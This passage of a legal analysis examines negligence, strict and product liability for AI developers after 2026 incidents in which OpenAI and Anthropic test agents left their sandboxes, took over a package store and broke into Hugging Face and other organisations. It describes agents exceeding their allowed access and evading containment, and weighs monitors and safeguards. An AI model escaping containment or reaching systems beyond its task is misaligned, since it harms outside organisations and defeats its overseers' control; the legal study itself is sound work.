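- Elsewhere, judges should recognise a duty covering any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent. Policy reasons should defeat that duty only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.
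- Juries should continue to examine the particular facts when deciding breach and whether the harm was too remote.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state that examines duty case by case, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this error, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's proposal, the family's case would go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had been careless. The proposal excludes purely financial loss, so it would not directly help Hugging Face.

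Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would relax the foreseeability test at a later stage, when the court decides whether the harm was too remote. He would hold a developer liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only modest refinement, because a claimant can already succeed if the category of harm was foreseeable. Selbst and his co-authors want courts to examine technical design decisions as claims about responsibility, and Abungu turns that idea into a rule about duty.

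Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident about what courts will do. They call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that judges sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. If so, two states could reach opposite results on the same facts, even if their judges use the same words.

### How broad a category is too broad

The strongest objection to Abungu is that almost any harm is foreseeable if the category is broad enough, and "misuse, misalignment or malfunction" covers nearly every way an agent could hurt someone. Writing about negligence in general, the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating also argue that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make people more careful, because they can't guard against what they can't anticipate.

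Abungu replies that his category only establishes a duty, and that a developer can still win by showing that it took reasonable care or that the harm was too remote. This defends his own proposal well, but Weil's is more vulnerable to the objection because it relaxes the test that would otherwise exclude freak accidents, although the claimant would still have to prove carelessness.

One way to choose a sensible description of the risk is to ask whether an engineer could have used it to decide what to guard against. "AI may cause harm" is too vague for that. "Agents will take over the package store on June 26" would be very useful, but nobody could have known it. "An agent in a hacking test may use a connected service to reach an outsider's computer" falls between the two. An engineer could see from it that every connected service needs examining, and it doesn't cover unrelated harms, such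 as an agent giving a tester dangerous medical advice.

### What was foreseeable before the Hugging Face attack

The same evidence gives different answers depending on how a court describes the risk.

| By this date in 2026 | New evidence available to OpenAI | Were the exact steps foreseeable? | Was a break-in at some outside company foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of May | Published warnings, including from its own researchers | No | Arguably |
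| May 26 | Agents had got online, and an internal team had seen forbidden internet access | No | Yes |
| June 27 | Agents were using the package store to reach other parts of the network | No | Yes, and more likely |
| July 7 | Agents had taken over the store | Only the use of the store as a way out | Very hard to deny |

There is a fairly strong argument that an escape was foreseeable at the start of May, because ExploitGym was a hacking test and van der Merwe and colleagues had published two years earlier their example of a computer worm escaping from a test. By July 7, OpenAI could not plausibly say that nobody had predicted an escape through the package store, though it could still say that nobody had predicted how agents would get into Hugging Face.

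OpenAI could reply that it had rebuilt the store and blocked the weak points it knew about. Those repairs are relevant to whether it took reasonable care, but they also show that OpenAI had recognised the danger. It could also say that its incident response leaders did not understand what the agents were doing. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to their employer, so this argument would probably not help much.

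A careless driver owes a duty to whoever happens to be on the road, even without knowing their names. This answers an objection that a follower of Cardozo might raise, that Hugging Face was only one of millions of companies with computers on the internet. Hugging Face was also a more likely target than most, because agents working on an AI benchmark might want to search its datasets, and other OpenAI agents had already created a repository there in May.

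Later defendants will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a cyberattack by a rogue AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen."

### Other people's mistakes as causes

A claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If it was careless to restart the tests on July 7, this would be easy to show, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in the restarted tests. OpenAI would more likely argue that an intervening cause broke the link between its conduct and the damage. Such a cause usually defeats a claim only if it was unforeseeable.

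One possible intervening cause is the flaw in JFrog's package store, which OpenAI reported to JFrog only on July 6. The flaw was previously unknown, but it may still have been foreseeable, because new flaws turn up in widely used software all the time and OpenAI was testing models on their ability to exploit such weaknesses. An intervening cause also normally happens after the defendant's carelessness, whereas this flaw existed before the agents used it to escape. If JFrog was careless too, a court could hold both companies responsible.

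Agents also used credentials exposed in a public dataset and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own servers. A burglar is still liable if the door was unlocked, but a claimant's carelessness can reduce its damages. In California, a company that lost $2 million and was 20% at fault would recover $1.6 million. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, generally bar a negligence claim if the claimant was even slightly at fault.

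Anthropic could argue that its contractor, Irregular, was at fault. A company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it is liable for its own. Anthropic was a party to the misunderstanding that left the connection open, and it wrote the misleading instructions. If a California court found both companies at fault, a victim could normally collect its full financial loss from either one, and the two companies would then divide the cost.

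Missing evidence does not always defeat a claim. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool. Nobody saw how it happened, partly because there was no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court therefore required the motel to prove that its failure to provide one had not caused the deaths. A company hacked by an agent could make a similar argument if the developer had failed to keep logs of what the agent did.

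### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A developer therefore cannot use the defence that the agent itself was the intervening cause.

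AB 316 bars developers from arguing that the agent caused the harm and they did not, but it does not make them automatically liable. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and a claimant in negligence still has to prove carelessness. A developer can therefore use much the same facts as in the forbidden defence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. If courts accept that argument freely, AB 316 will change little in negligence cases.

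### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

Computer-crime law covers the kind of loss that negligence law tends to exclude. California's computer-crime statute lets a computer's owner sue for the cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything, even if the intruder did neither. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss.

Computer-crime laws were written for people who break in on purpose. The main California offences require someone to act knowingly, and the federal offences that best fit a break-in require intentional access. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also rules out civil claims under it for negligently designed software. A company hacked through someone else's carelessness may therefore be unable to recover its loss under either computer-crime law or negligence law.

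Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not legally an employee. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find criminal intent in anything that isn't human. Calo thinks a prosecution of the company would probably fail, because prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness.

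Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that is suing OpenAI, has tried to get round this problem by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out. Responders who traced the network scan and rebuilt the package store were trying to find out, even if they did not do enough. LASST would have a stronger case if internal records showed that somebody expected another escape and chose not to look into it.

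### Lawsuits so far

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time", eNCA reports. He wants lawmakers to address this kind of attack. No hacked company is known to have sued an AI developer for negligence over the 2026 incidents.

LASST filed its suit on September 29 in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets it rely on alleged breaches of other laws, including the computer-crime statute. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

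LASST has to show that it was itself harmed, and says that its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the attack. This argument has a reasonable chance because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue under the same law on the ground that its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy.

In November, four non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*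 that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations and endangering state and private computer systems. In August, 15 other state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026).

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes Hugging Face's decision not to sue to "structural reasons". Hugging Face would also have reason to be cautious, since OpenAI is a customer and Hugging Face may be unable to recover much of its loss in negligence. Even if it did sue, the case might not reach judgment for years, if at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable injury and damage claims settle before judgment and that the rest can take years.

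## Judging whether reasonable care was taken

No court has yet decided whether any company took reasonable care in the tests of 2026. If a negligence case reached trial, the judge would probably ask the jury what a reasonably careful company would have done in the same situation. That instruction gives little help in deciding how much a company should spend to avoid a small chance of harm. Lawyers have a more exact test, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the federal appeals court in New York about a sunken barge.

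### The cost-risk test

In January 1944, two men working from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbor. The lines soon gave way, and six barges drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The *Anna C* sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

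Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Hand applied the test narrowly. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbor where crews were constantly moving barges. He left open whether an attendant had to stay at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

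Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company discovers that agents have taken over part of its test environment. A two-week pause to rebuild it would cost $5 million and cut the chance of an intrusion at another company from 10% to 1%. If an intrusion would cost outsiders $20 million, the pause is worth

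(0.10 − 0.01) × $20 million = $1.8 million.

That is less than the pause costs, so the test does not require the pause. If an intrusion would cost $100 million, the pause is worth $9 million and leaving it out is careless. The test requires the pause once the loss from an intrusion exceeds about $56 million.

The company also has to consider cheaper precautions. Suppose that spending $50,000 to replace the service the agents had taken over would by itself cut the chance of the loss from 10% to 4%. That reduction is worth $1.2 million even with the smaller loss, so the company has to replace the service. The pause would then cut the chance only from 4% to 1%. With a loss of $100 million, that is worth $3 million, which is too little for the test to require the pause. A claimant will therefore usually do best to identify the cheapest precaution that would have worked.

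### Rare and very large losses

In the example, every intrusion costs the same. In reality, most might be minor and a few disastrous, for instance if agents damaged a hospital's systems. Suppose an ordinary intrusion costs $20 million and a disastrous one $10 billion.

| Share of intrusions that are disastrous | Average loss | Value of the pause | Does the test require a $5 million pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
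| None | $20 million | $1.8 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 million | $2.7 million | No |
| 1 in 280 | $56 million | $5 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 100 | $120 million | $10.8 million | Yes |

Nobody has the data to tell whether the true share is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, so experts for the two sides could reach opposite answers without either making an obvious mistake.

The formula also treats a certain loss of $10 million as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion. Most people would pay more to avoid the second, which is why they buy insurance. A jury that considers what a reasonable person would do, without doing the arithmetic, might therefore demand more care than the formula requires.

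If L includes the end of civilisation, the formula gives almost no guidance. It would justify any precaution that reduces the probability at all, including cancelling the test. But the company could reply that the test helps to prevent the same catastrophe, so cancelling it would also risk an enormous loss.

These problems matter less when a precaution is cheap enough to be justified even by the lowest plausible estimates of the risk. A jury doesn't need to estimate the chance of a disaster to decide whether a company should have spent a few thousand dollars to prevent an ordinary break-in.

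### Why following custom is no complete defence

A company might reply that nobody else in its industry takes the precaution. Hand had already dealt with this argument in a case about two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. The tugs passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day and each lost a barge off New Jersey. With radio receivers, they could have picked up a weather warning in time to take shelter. Some tugs carried radios, but this was not the general custom.

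In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held that following common practice did not excuse the tugs' owner from liability. He accepted that common practice is usually careful practice, but wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The barges were also unfit for the voyage, so their owner could recover only half its loss from the tugs.

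Custom is still useful evidence. If several laboratories check their sandboxes before every run, a competitor will find it hard to argue that such checks are impractical.

### How courts use technical standards

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined how courts treat written standards. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near words such as "liability", and checked by hand which decisions discussed standards in a relevant way. They found 107 such cases, many about physical products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

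Researchers have found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat a violation as enough by itself. Most disputes are about what a standard can be used to prove. A Mississippi court would not accept a standard published in 1975 as proof of what engineers widely knew in 1974, but a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Some courts have excluded workplace safety rules from claims against manufacturers because the rules were written for employers.

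Legislatures can give standards more weight. For years, a Michigan law protected the makers of federally approved drugs from most liability, even when a jury might have found them negligent.

Custom deserves respect partly because it reflects what an industry has learned from its accidents. AI standards are appearing before AI companies have much of that experience, so Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use them mainly as evidence. An expert could use a standard to explain what a competent safety process looks like, and a claimant could use one to show that a precaution was feasible. A company cannot count on a risk-management framework to protect it from liability, even if it follows the framework.

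The dates of published guidance matter when judging the 2026 incidents. The six security agencies published their guidance on agents in May, so it is evidence of what OpenAI could have known in July. The more detailed US guidance came out in October. It could help show that a precaution was practical, but it is poor evidence of what engineers knew three months earlier.

The survey covers only reported decisions, and Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that it is not comprehensive. They disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the findings from their outlines and case summaries. At least one footnote merges two cases into one. The main finding is consistent with long-established law and would probably hold in a better sample, but the finer patterns are less certain.

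### Whether software has a standard of reasonable practice

Expert evidence about good practice is most useful when experts broadly agree. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, doubts that software experts do. People have long tried to define reasonable software development but remain sharply divided, and there is little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer.

Choi suggests that courts could judge AI developers as they judge doctors and lawyers, by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine meets this standard even if most doctors disagree. Developers would still be liable for practices that nobody in the field would defend. Choi also sees some hope of agreement within the AI field, because it is fairly small and its most capable systems use similar methods.

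A standard based on custom would bring back much of the defence that Hand rejected. Hurwitz and Lu think courts may be reluctant to adopt such a standard for AI engineers, who, unlike doctors, have no licensing body to discipline them. Patients also choose their doctors, whereas Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

Choi's doubt is most persuasive when a claimant says that a company trained its model badly, because experts disagree about how to train a safe one. Keeping a hacking test away from other people's computers is a narrower problem, and security engineers had agreed on isolation, minimal permissions and separate logins before July 2026.

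### Later improvements as evidence

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 407*, a claimant cannot prove negligence by pointing to safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic added after the incidents, if those safeguards would have made the earlier harm less likely. California, where most of the lawsuits are, has a similar rule. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to repair something dangerous for fear that a jury would treat the repair as an admission of negligence.

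A claimant can still use evidence of later improvements for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. vLex's *§ 13.08 Admissibility for Other Purposes* cites a case about a B-52 bomber crash in which the court let the claimant show that the manufacturer had later changed the design of a part. It also warns that the feasibility exception could defeat the rule, because asking whether a precaution was feasible is often nearly the same as asking whether it was negligent to leave it out.

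OpenAI could probably keep evidence of its August redesign from a jury by conceding that the redesign was feasible in July. If an OpenAI engineer testified that stricter isolation was impossible, the claimant could respond that OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes on July 20.

The rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm, according to a 1997 committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). OpenAI repaired its package store on July 5 and 6, before agents broke into Hugging Face, so the rule would not exclude those repairs. OpenAI could use them to show it had responded to the problem, and a claimant could use them to show OpenAI knew about the danger.

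Courts disagree about some details of the rule. *Who Knew?*, a law review article, discusses whether it should protect a company that improved its product before learning that anyone had been hurt. The rule's wording suggests that it does, but such a company was not worrying about a lawsuit when it made the change. The question could arise in Anthropic's case because months passed between its first intrusions and their discovery.

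McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, points out that the rule never defines which measures it covers. This could matter for OpenAI's technical report, which describes both an investigation and repairs. Many federal courts let juries hear about an investigation after an accident, even when they exclude evidence of the repairs that followed.

### OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7 is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had administrator control of the package store. By then, agents had exploited two different flaws in the store, one in May and one in June, and ExploitGym was designed to measure how well they could do this. OpenAI blocked the weak points it knew about, then installed a new copy of the store's software in the same position.

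OpenAI says its test environment had multiple security measures. But the package store provided a way around the control on direct internet access, so OpenAI was in effect relying on one layer of security for traffic leaving the sandbox, and it knew that layer had just failed.

OpenAI's own estimates suggest that other precautions would have helped.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's estimate of its effect | Would it have interfered with the test? |
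|---|---|---|
| Filters used in its products to block hacking | Would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe | Yes, because the test measures hacking |
| Instructions and software from its coding product | Attacks on systems outside the task can fall to under 1% of the rate with the simpler test prompts | Possibly a little |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined | Not much, if it allowed attacks on the practice target |
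| Its current monitoring of written reasoning | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face | No |

The last three precautions would have preserved most of the test's value. OpenAI already had the product instructions and was monitoring the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, though it had not focused this monitoring on research tests. Extending these tools would have taken much less work than inventing new ones.

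These estimates are less conclusive than they look. OpenAI calls the figures for the instructions and the reviewing model preliminary. It expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also prevents nothing if staff let the run continue, as they did on June 27. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. About 700 agents joined the attack, so seven would have remained, and one capable agent might have been able to break in alone.

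OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It designed the tests to run without direct internet access. When it found the compromise, it rebuilt the store and blocked the weak points it knew about before restarting. The agents then escaped through a separate flaw that nobody had found before, so OpenAI could not have repaired it in advance.

OpenAI runs these evaluations to learn what safeguards a model needs before release, so stopping them would set back safety work as well as cost money. That setback counts toward B, the burden of taking precautions. But a claimant would argue that OpenAI should have delayed the tests, and a delay would have preserved most of their benefit. The tests were also less urgent for the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

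Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. A large company receives many alerts, and the ones that preceded a disaster look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time. OpenAI's timeline shows agents writing a file to the store as early as April 20 and relaying traffic through it on June 4, but the report does not say that anyone noticed either event at the time. A fair jury would ignore what staff could not reasonably have known, but it would still have to consider what responders found on June 27 and July 5, before the restart.

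Some outsiders blamed OpenAI almost immediately. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that OpenAI presented a failure of its own controls as proof of how capable its models were. She quotes two security practitioners who shared this view. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, of IANS Research, thought OpenAI's controls had failed badly and strongly suspected that the fault lay in its testing laboratory. Practitioners disagreed about what mattered most. Sean Cassidy, who runs information security at the financial technology company Plaid, thought no day had ever been more important for the field.

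Klonick's article, published on July 29 before OpenAI's technical report, concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The report undermines that description, since the agents had to find and exploit unknown flaws, but it also shows that staff had clear warnings, which supports the broader criticism. OpenAI's emphasis on its models' abilities does little to help its defence. A more capable hacking agent is more likely to escape and can do more damage, so testing it calls for more care.

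On the published evidence, OpenAI probably breached its duty of care when it restarted the tests. It had just seen agents take over the store, had no good reason to think they couldn't exploit the store's remaining flaws, and could have waited until it had replaced the store or added independent controls. OpenAI was probably also careless in deciding on June 27 to let the run continue, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. The argument for breach is weaker before late May, when OpenAI had general warnings but less evidence that its own sandbox was failing.

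### Anthropic's conduct

Neither Anthropic nor its contractor, Irregular, had checked that the internet connection was closed, so Anthropic's models did not need to find an unknown flaw to get online. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during runs or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

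A ten-second connection test before each of the 141,006 runs would have used about 390 hours of computer time. At a hypothetical price of $50 an hour, that is about $20,000, plus the time to write the test. Three organisations had to deal with intrusions from those runs, and one intrusion exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. The test seems worth its cost on any plausible figures.

Other checks would have been just as easy. Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website, which somebody could have discovered by typing the name into a browser. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April, so a similar review in May might have prevented later ones.

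Anthropic can say in its defence that it meant the tests to be isolated and reasonably relied on a specialist contractor to isolate them. It had no earlier alarm comparable to OpenAI's, and six runs out of 141,006 is a very small proportion. It also says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a way of learning from mistakes and not an admission of legal fault.

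Relying on a contractor would be a better answer if the two companies had clearly agreed who would check the connection. Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access, so it should have confirmed that this was true. The small proportion doesn't help much either, because the check would have taken so little effort.

Anthropic has contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, partly because its models used an open path instead of exploiting a new vulnerability. This may reflect better on the models, but it weakens the company's position in a negligence case, since an open path is much easier to find and close. Anthropic can take more credit for searching its records before any victim complained and for contacting the organisations affected. Those steps help its reputation for honesty but cannot undo a breach that had already happened.

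Anthropic therefore probably breached its duty too, by leaving out a basic check. Its mistake was simpler than OpenAI's and would have been cheaper to avoid. But nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic saw an intrusion and let the tests continue. A claimant would find it much harder to prove gross negligence or recklessness against Anthropic than against OpenAI, whose staff had watched agents use the package store to reach other parts of its network.

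## Liability that does not depend on carelessness

If a jury decided that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, Hugging Face would recover nothing for negligence. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US law already applies it to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and to some defective products.

### The risk that remains after reasonable care

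Someone blasting a tunnel can take every precaution and still send debris where nobody expected it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI is similar because its safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro adds that in a negligence case, judges and juries may have to interpret the latest research before they can decide what reasonable care was. Strict liability avoids that question and gives companies a financial reason to develop better safeguards.

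Suppose a company takes every precaution that the cost-risk test requires, but each trial run of its AI system still carries a 1% chance of an intrusion that would cost outsiders $100 million. Outsiders then bear an expected loss of $1 million per trial run, and they have no negligence claim for it.

Companies' fear that their own records will help someone sue them also comes partly from negligence law. A commenter in a forum debate on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* warned that this fear gives companies an incentive not to gather evidence of risk. Strict liability weakens that incentive because the company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew. Some incentive remains, since knowledge can still expose a company to punitive damages.

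### Abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from an English mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had hired competent people to build the reservoir and had not been careless himself.

Many US courts use six factors from the 1977 edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of state law by the American Law Institute:

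- The activity creates a high risk of harm to people or property.
- Any harm is likely to be great.
- Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
- The activity is uncommon.
- It is unsuitable for the place where it happens.
- Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A judge weighs these factors and need not find all six. The institute's 2010 version has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

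A federal appeals court applied the third factor strictly in a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The rail yard's operator spent almost $1 million on the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability because careful maintenance and inspection of the car could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

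### Whether advanced AI qualifies

Porcaro calls the OpenAI case "a perfect example" because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. That description supports a negligence claim better than it supports his own argument. A sandbox with no outside connection would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, just as a sound tank car would have held the chemical.

"Advanced AI" is also too broad a category for this test, because the answers depend on what a company does with the model.

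| Activity | Would a serious risk remain after reasonable care? | Is it uncommon? |
|---|---|---|
| An office assistant drafts letters | Probably not | No |
| A consumer's agent browses and shops | Possibly | Less and less |
| A developer runs a hacking test in a sealed sandbox | Probably not | Yes |
| An evaluator runs a hacking test with live internet access | Probably | Yes |

The British test, in which AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, is therefore a better example than OpenAI's. A defendant might reply that AI is now in common use even if few organisations test it this way. Courts have treated household electricity as common although only a few companies supply it. But the reply seems weak, because people who use a chatbot at work have not accepted hacking tests as part of ordinary life.

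The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage. Most of the harm from the 2026 incidents was stolen data and time spent investigating. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially when a cyberattack has physical effects. A claimant whose factory caught fire after an agent interfered with its controls would have a much better case than Hugging Face.

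Strict liability for a dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 case from Washington state, vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a farm into killing their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because people regard blasting as dangerous for other reasons, such as flying debris.

Gabriel Weil made an earlier, more ambitious version of this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His main concern is that developers do not know how to make very capable systems reliably pursue the intended goals. If that is right, a serious risk remains even when a developer is careful, so Weil's argument meets the third factor better than Porcaro's example does. The catastrophes he fears would also be physical.

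But no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose each test carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 million intrusion and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds an expected loss of $1 million per test. To make the company bear that loss, a court would have to add

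$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

to the damages each time the smaller intrusion happened. That is fifty times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and states usually require malice or recklessness for any such award. Courts would have to change a good deal of existing law to adopt Weil's proposal, and the probability of the disaster would be very hard to establish.

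The forum post makes a different comparison, arguing that a person or company running a model should be as liable for its actions as for their own, under both criminal and civil law. Some commenters compared AI to livestock, whose owners pay for damage when the animals stray but do not become criminals. One said that someone whose dog bites a stranger should pay the medical bills, but that treating the owner as if they had intentionally bitten the victim would be "frankly deranged".

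Where no statute provides otherwise, the traditional rule for dogs makes owners strictly liable only if they knew that their particular dog was dangerous. A court following that rule could hold a developer strictly liable once the developer knew that its agents tended to leave their test environments, as OpenAI did by late May.

### The case against strict liability

A developer that pays for every harm may run fewer tests. Suppose a careful test is worth $1 million to the developer and exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $1.5 million. The developer would run the test under negligence law but cancel it under strict liability. Cancelling saves society $500,000 if nobody else benefits from the test, but costs society $1.5 million if the results would also help others avoid $2 million in harm.

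This is a strong argument against a rule that covers only testing. If developers were also strictly liable for released models, they would have more reason to test, because finding a dangerous flaw before release could save them a great deal of money. They could also reduce what they owed by isolating the tests.

Some victims can prevent harm more easily than the developer can. OpenAI's agents used credentials that somebody had left exposed and an application that a customer of Modal had left open to the public. Fixing either problem might take minutes and would keep out human attackers too. Compensating owners in full would weaken their reason to fix such problems, though many courts now reduce an award when the claimant was careless, even under strict liability. The developer is still usually better placed to stop its agents from reaching strangers' computers.

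Useful work could also disappear under strict liability. One participant in the forum debate predicted that companies would become as defensive as people in other fields who fear being sued. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the rule could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for a customer's mistakes might well prefer to do the customer's job itself and keep the profit.

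The effect on open models depends on who is liable. If it is whoever runs the model, a developer could avoid liability by publishing the weights and leaving others to run them. But businesses might prefer to pay Anthropic to run Claude, because Anthropic would then carry the risk. Companies could also put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, and a subsidiary worth $10 million can't pay for a $1 billion loss. Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, would help with ordinary losses but not with catastrophes.

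### Product liability and models nobody sold

US product liability law makes commercial sellers pay when defective products injure people, including bystanders, or damage property. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked wheel, and the manufacturer is liable for it however careful it was. A *design defect* affects every copy, and many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A *warning defect* is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings.

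Copies of a model are normally identical, so most claims about AI will concern design or warnings. Juries will have to consider what a reasonable developer could have done, which brings back much of the difficulty Porcaro wanted to avoid.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

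Product liability is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI never sold the prototype that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which a few of the agents used, but was running it in its own test. JFrog sold its package store, so a claimant could argue that the store's flaw was a defect. The limits on recovering purely financial loss would still apply.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

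On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. The jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

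McGee's obvious carelessness reduced Tesla's share but did not excuse the company. An agent's developer could face the same result if a user approved a dangerous action without reading it. But more than four fifths of the $243 million was punitive, and Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. So most of the award depended on how badly Tesla had behaved, even though the claims were for product liability.

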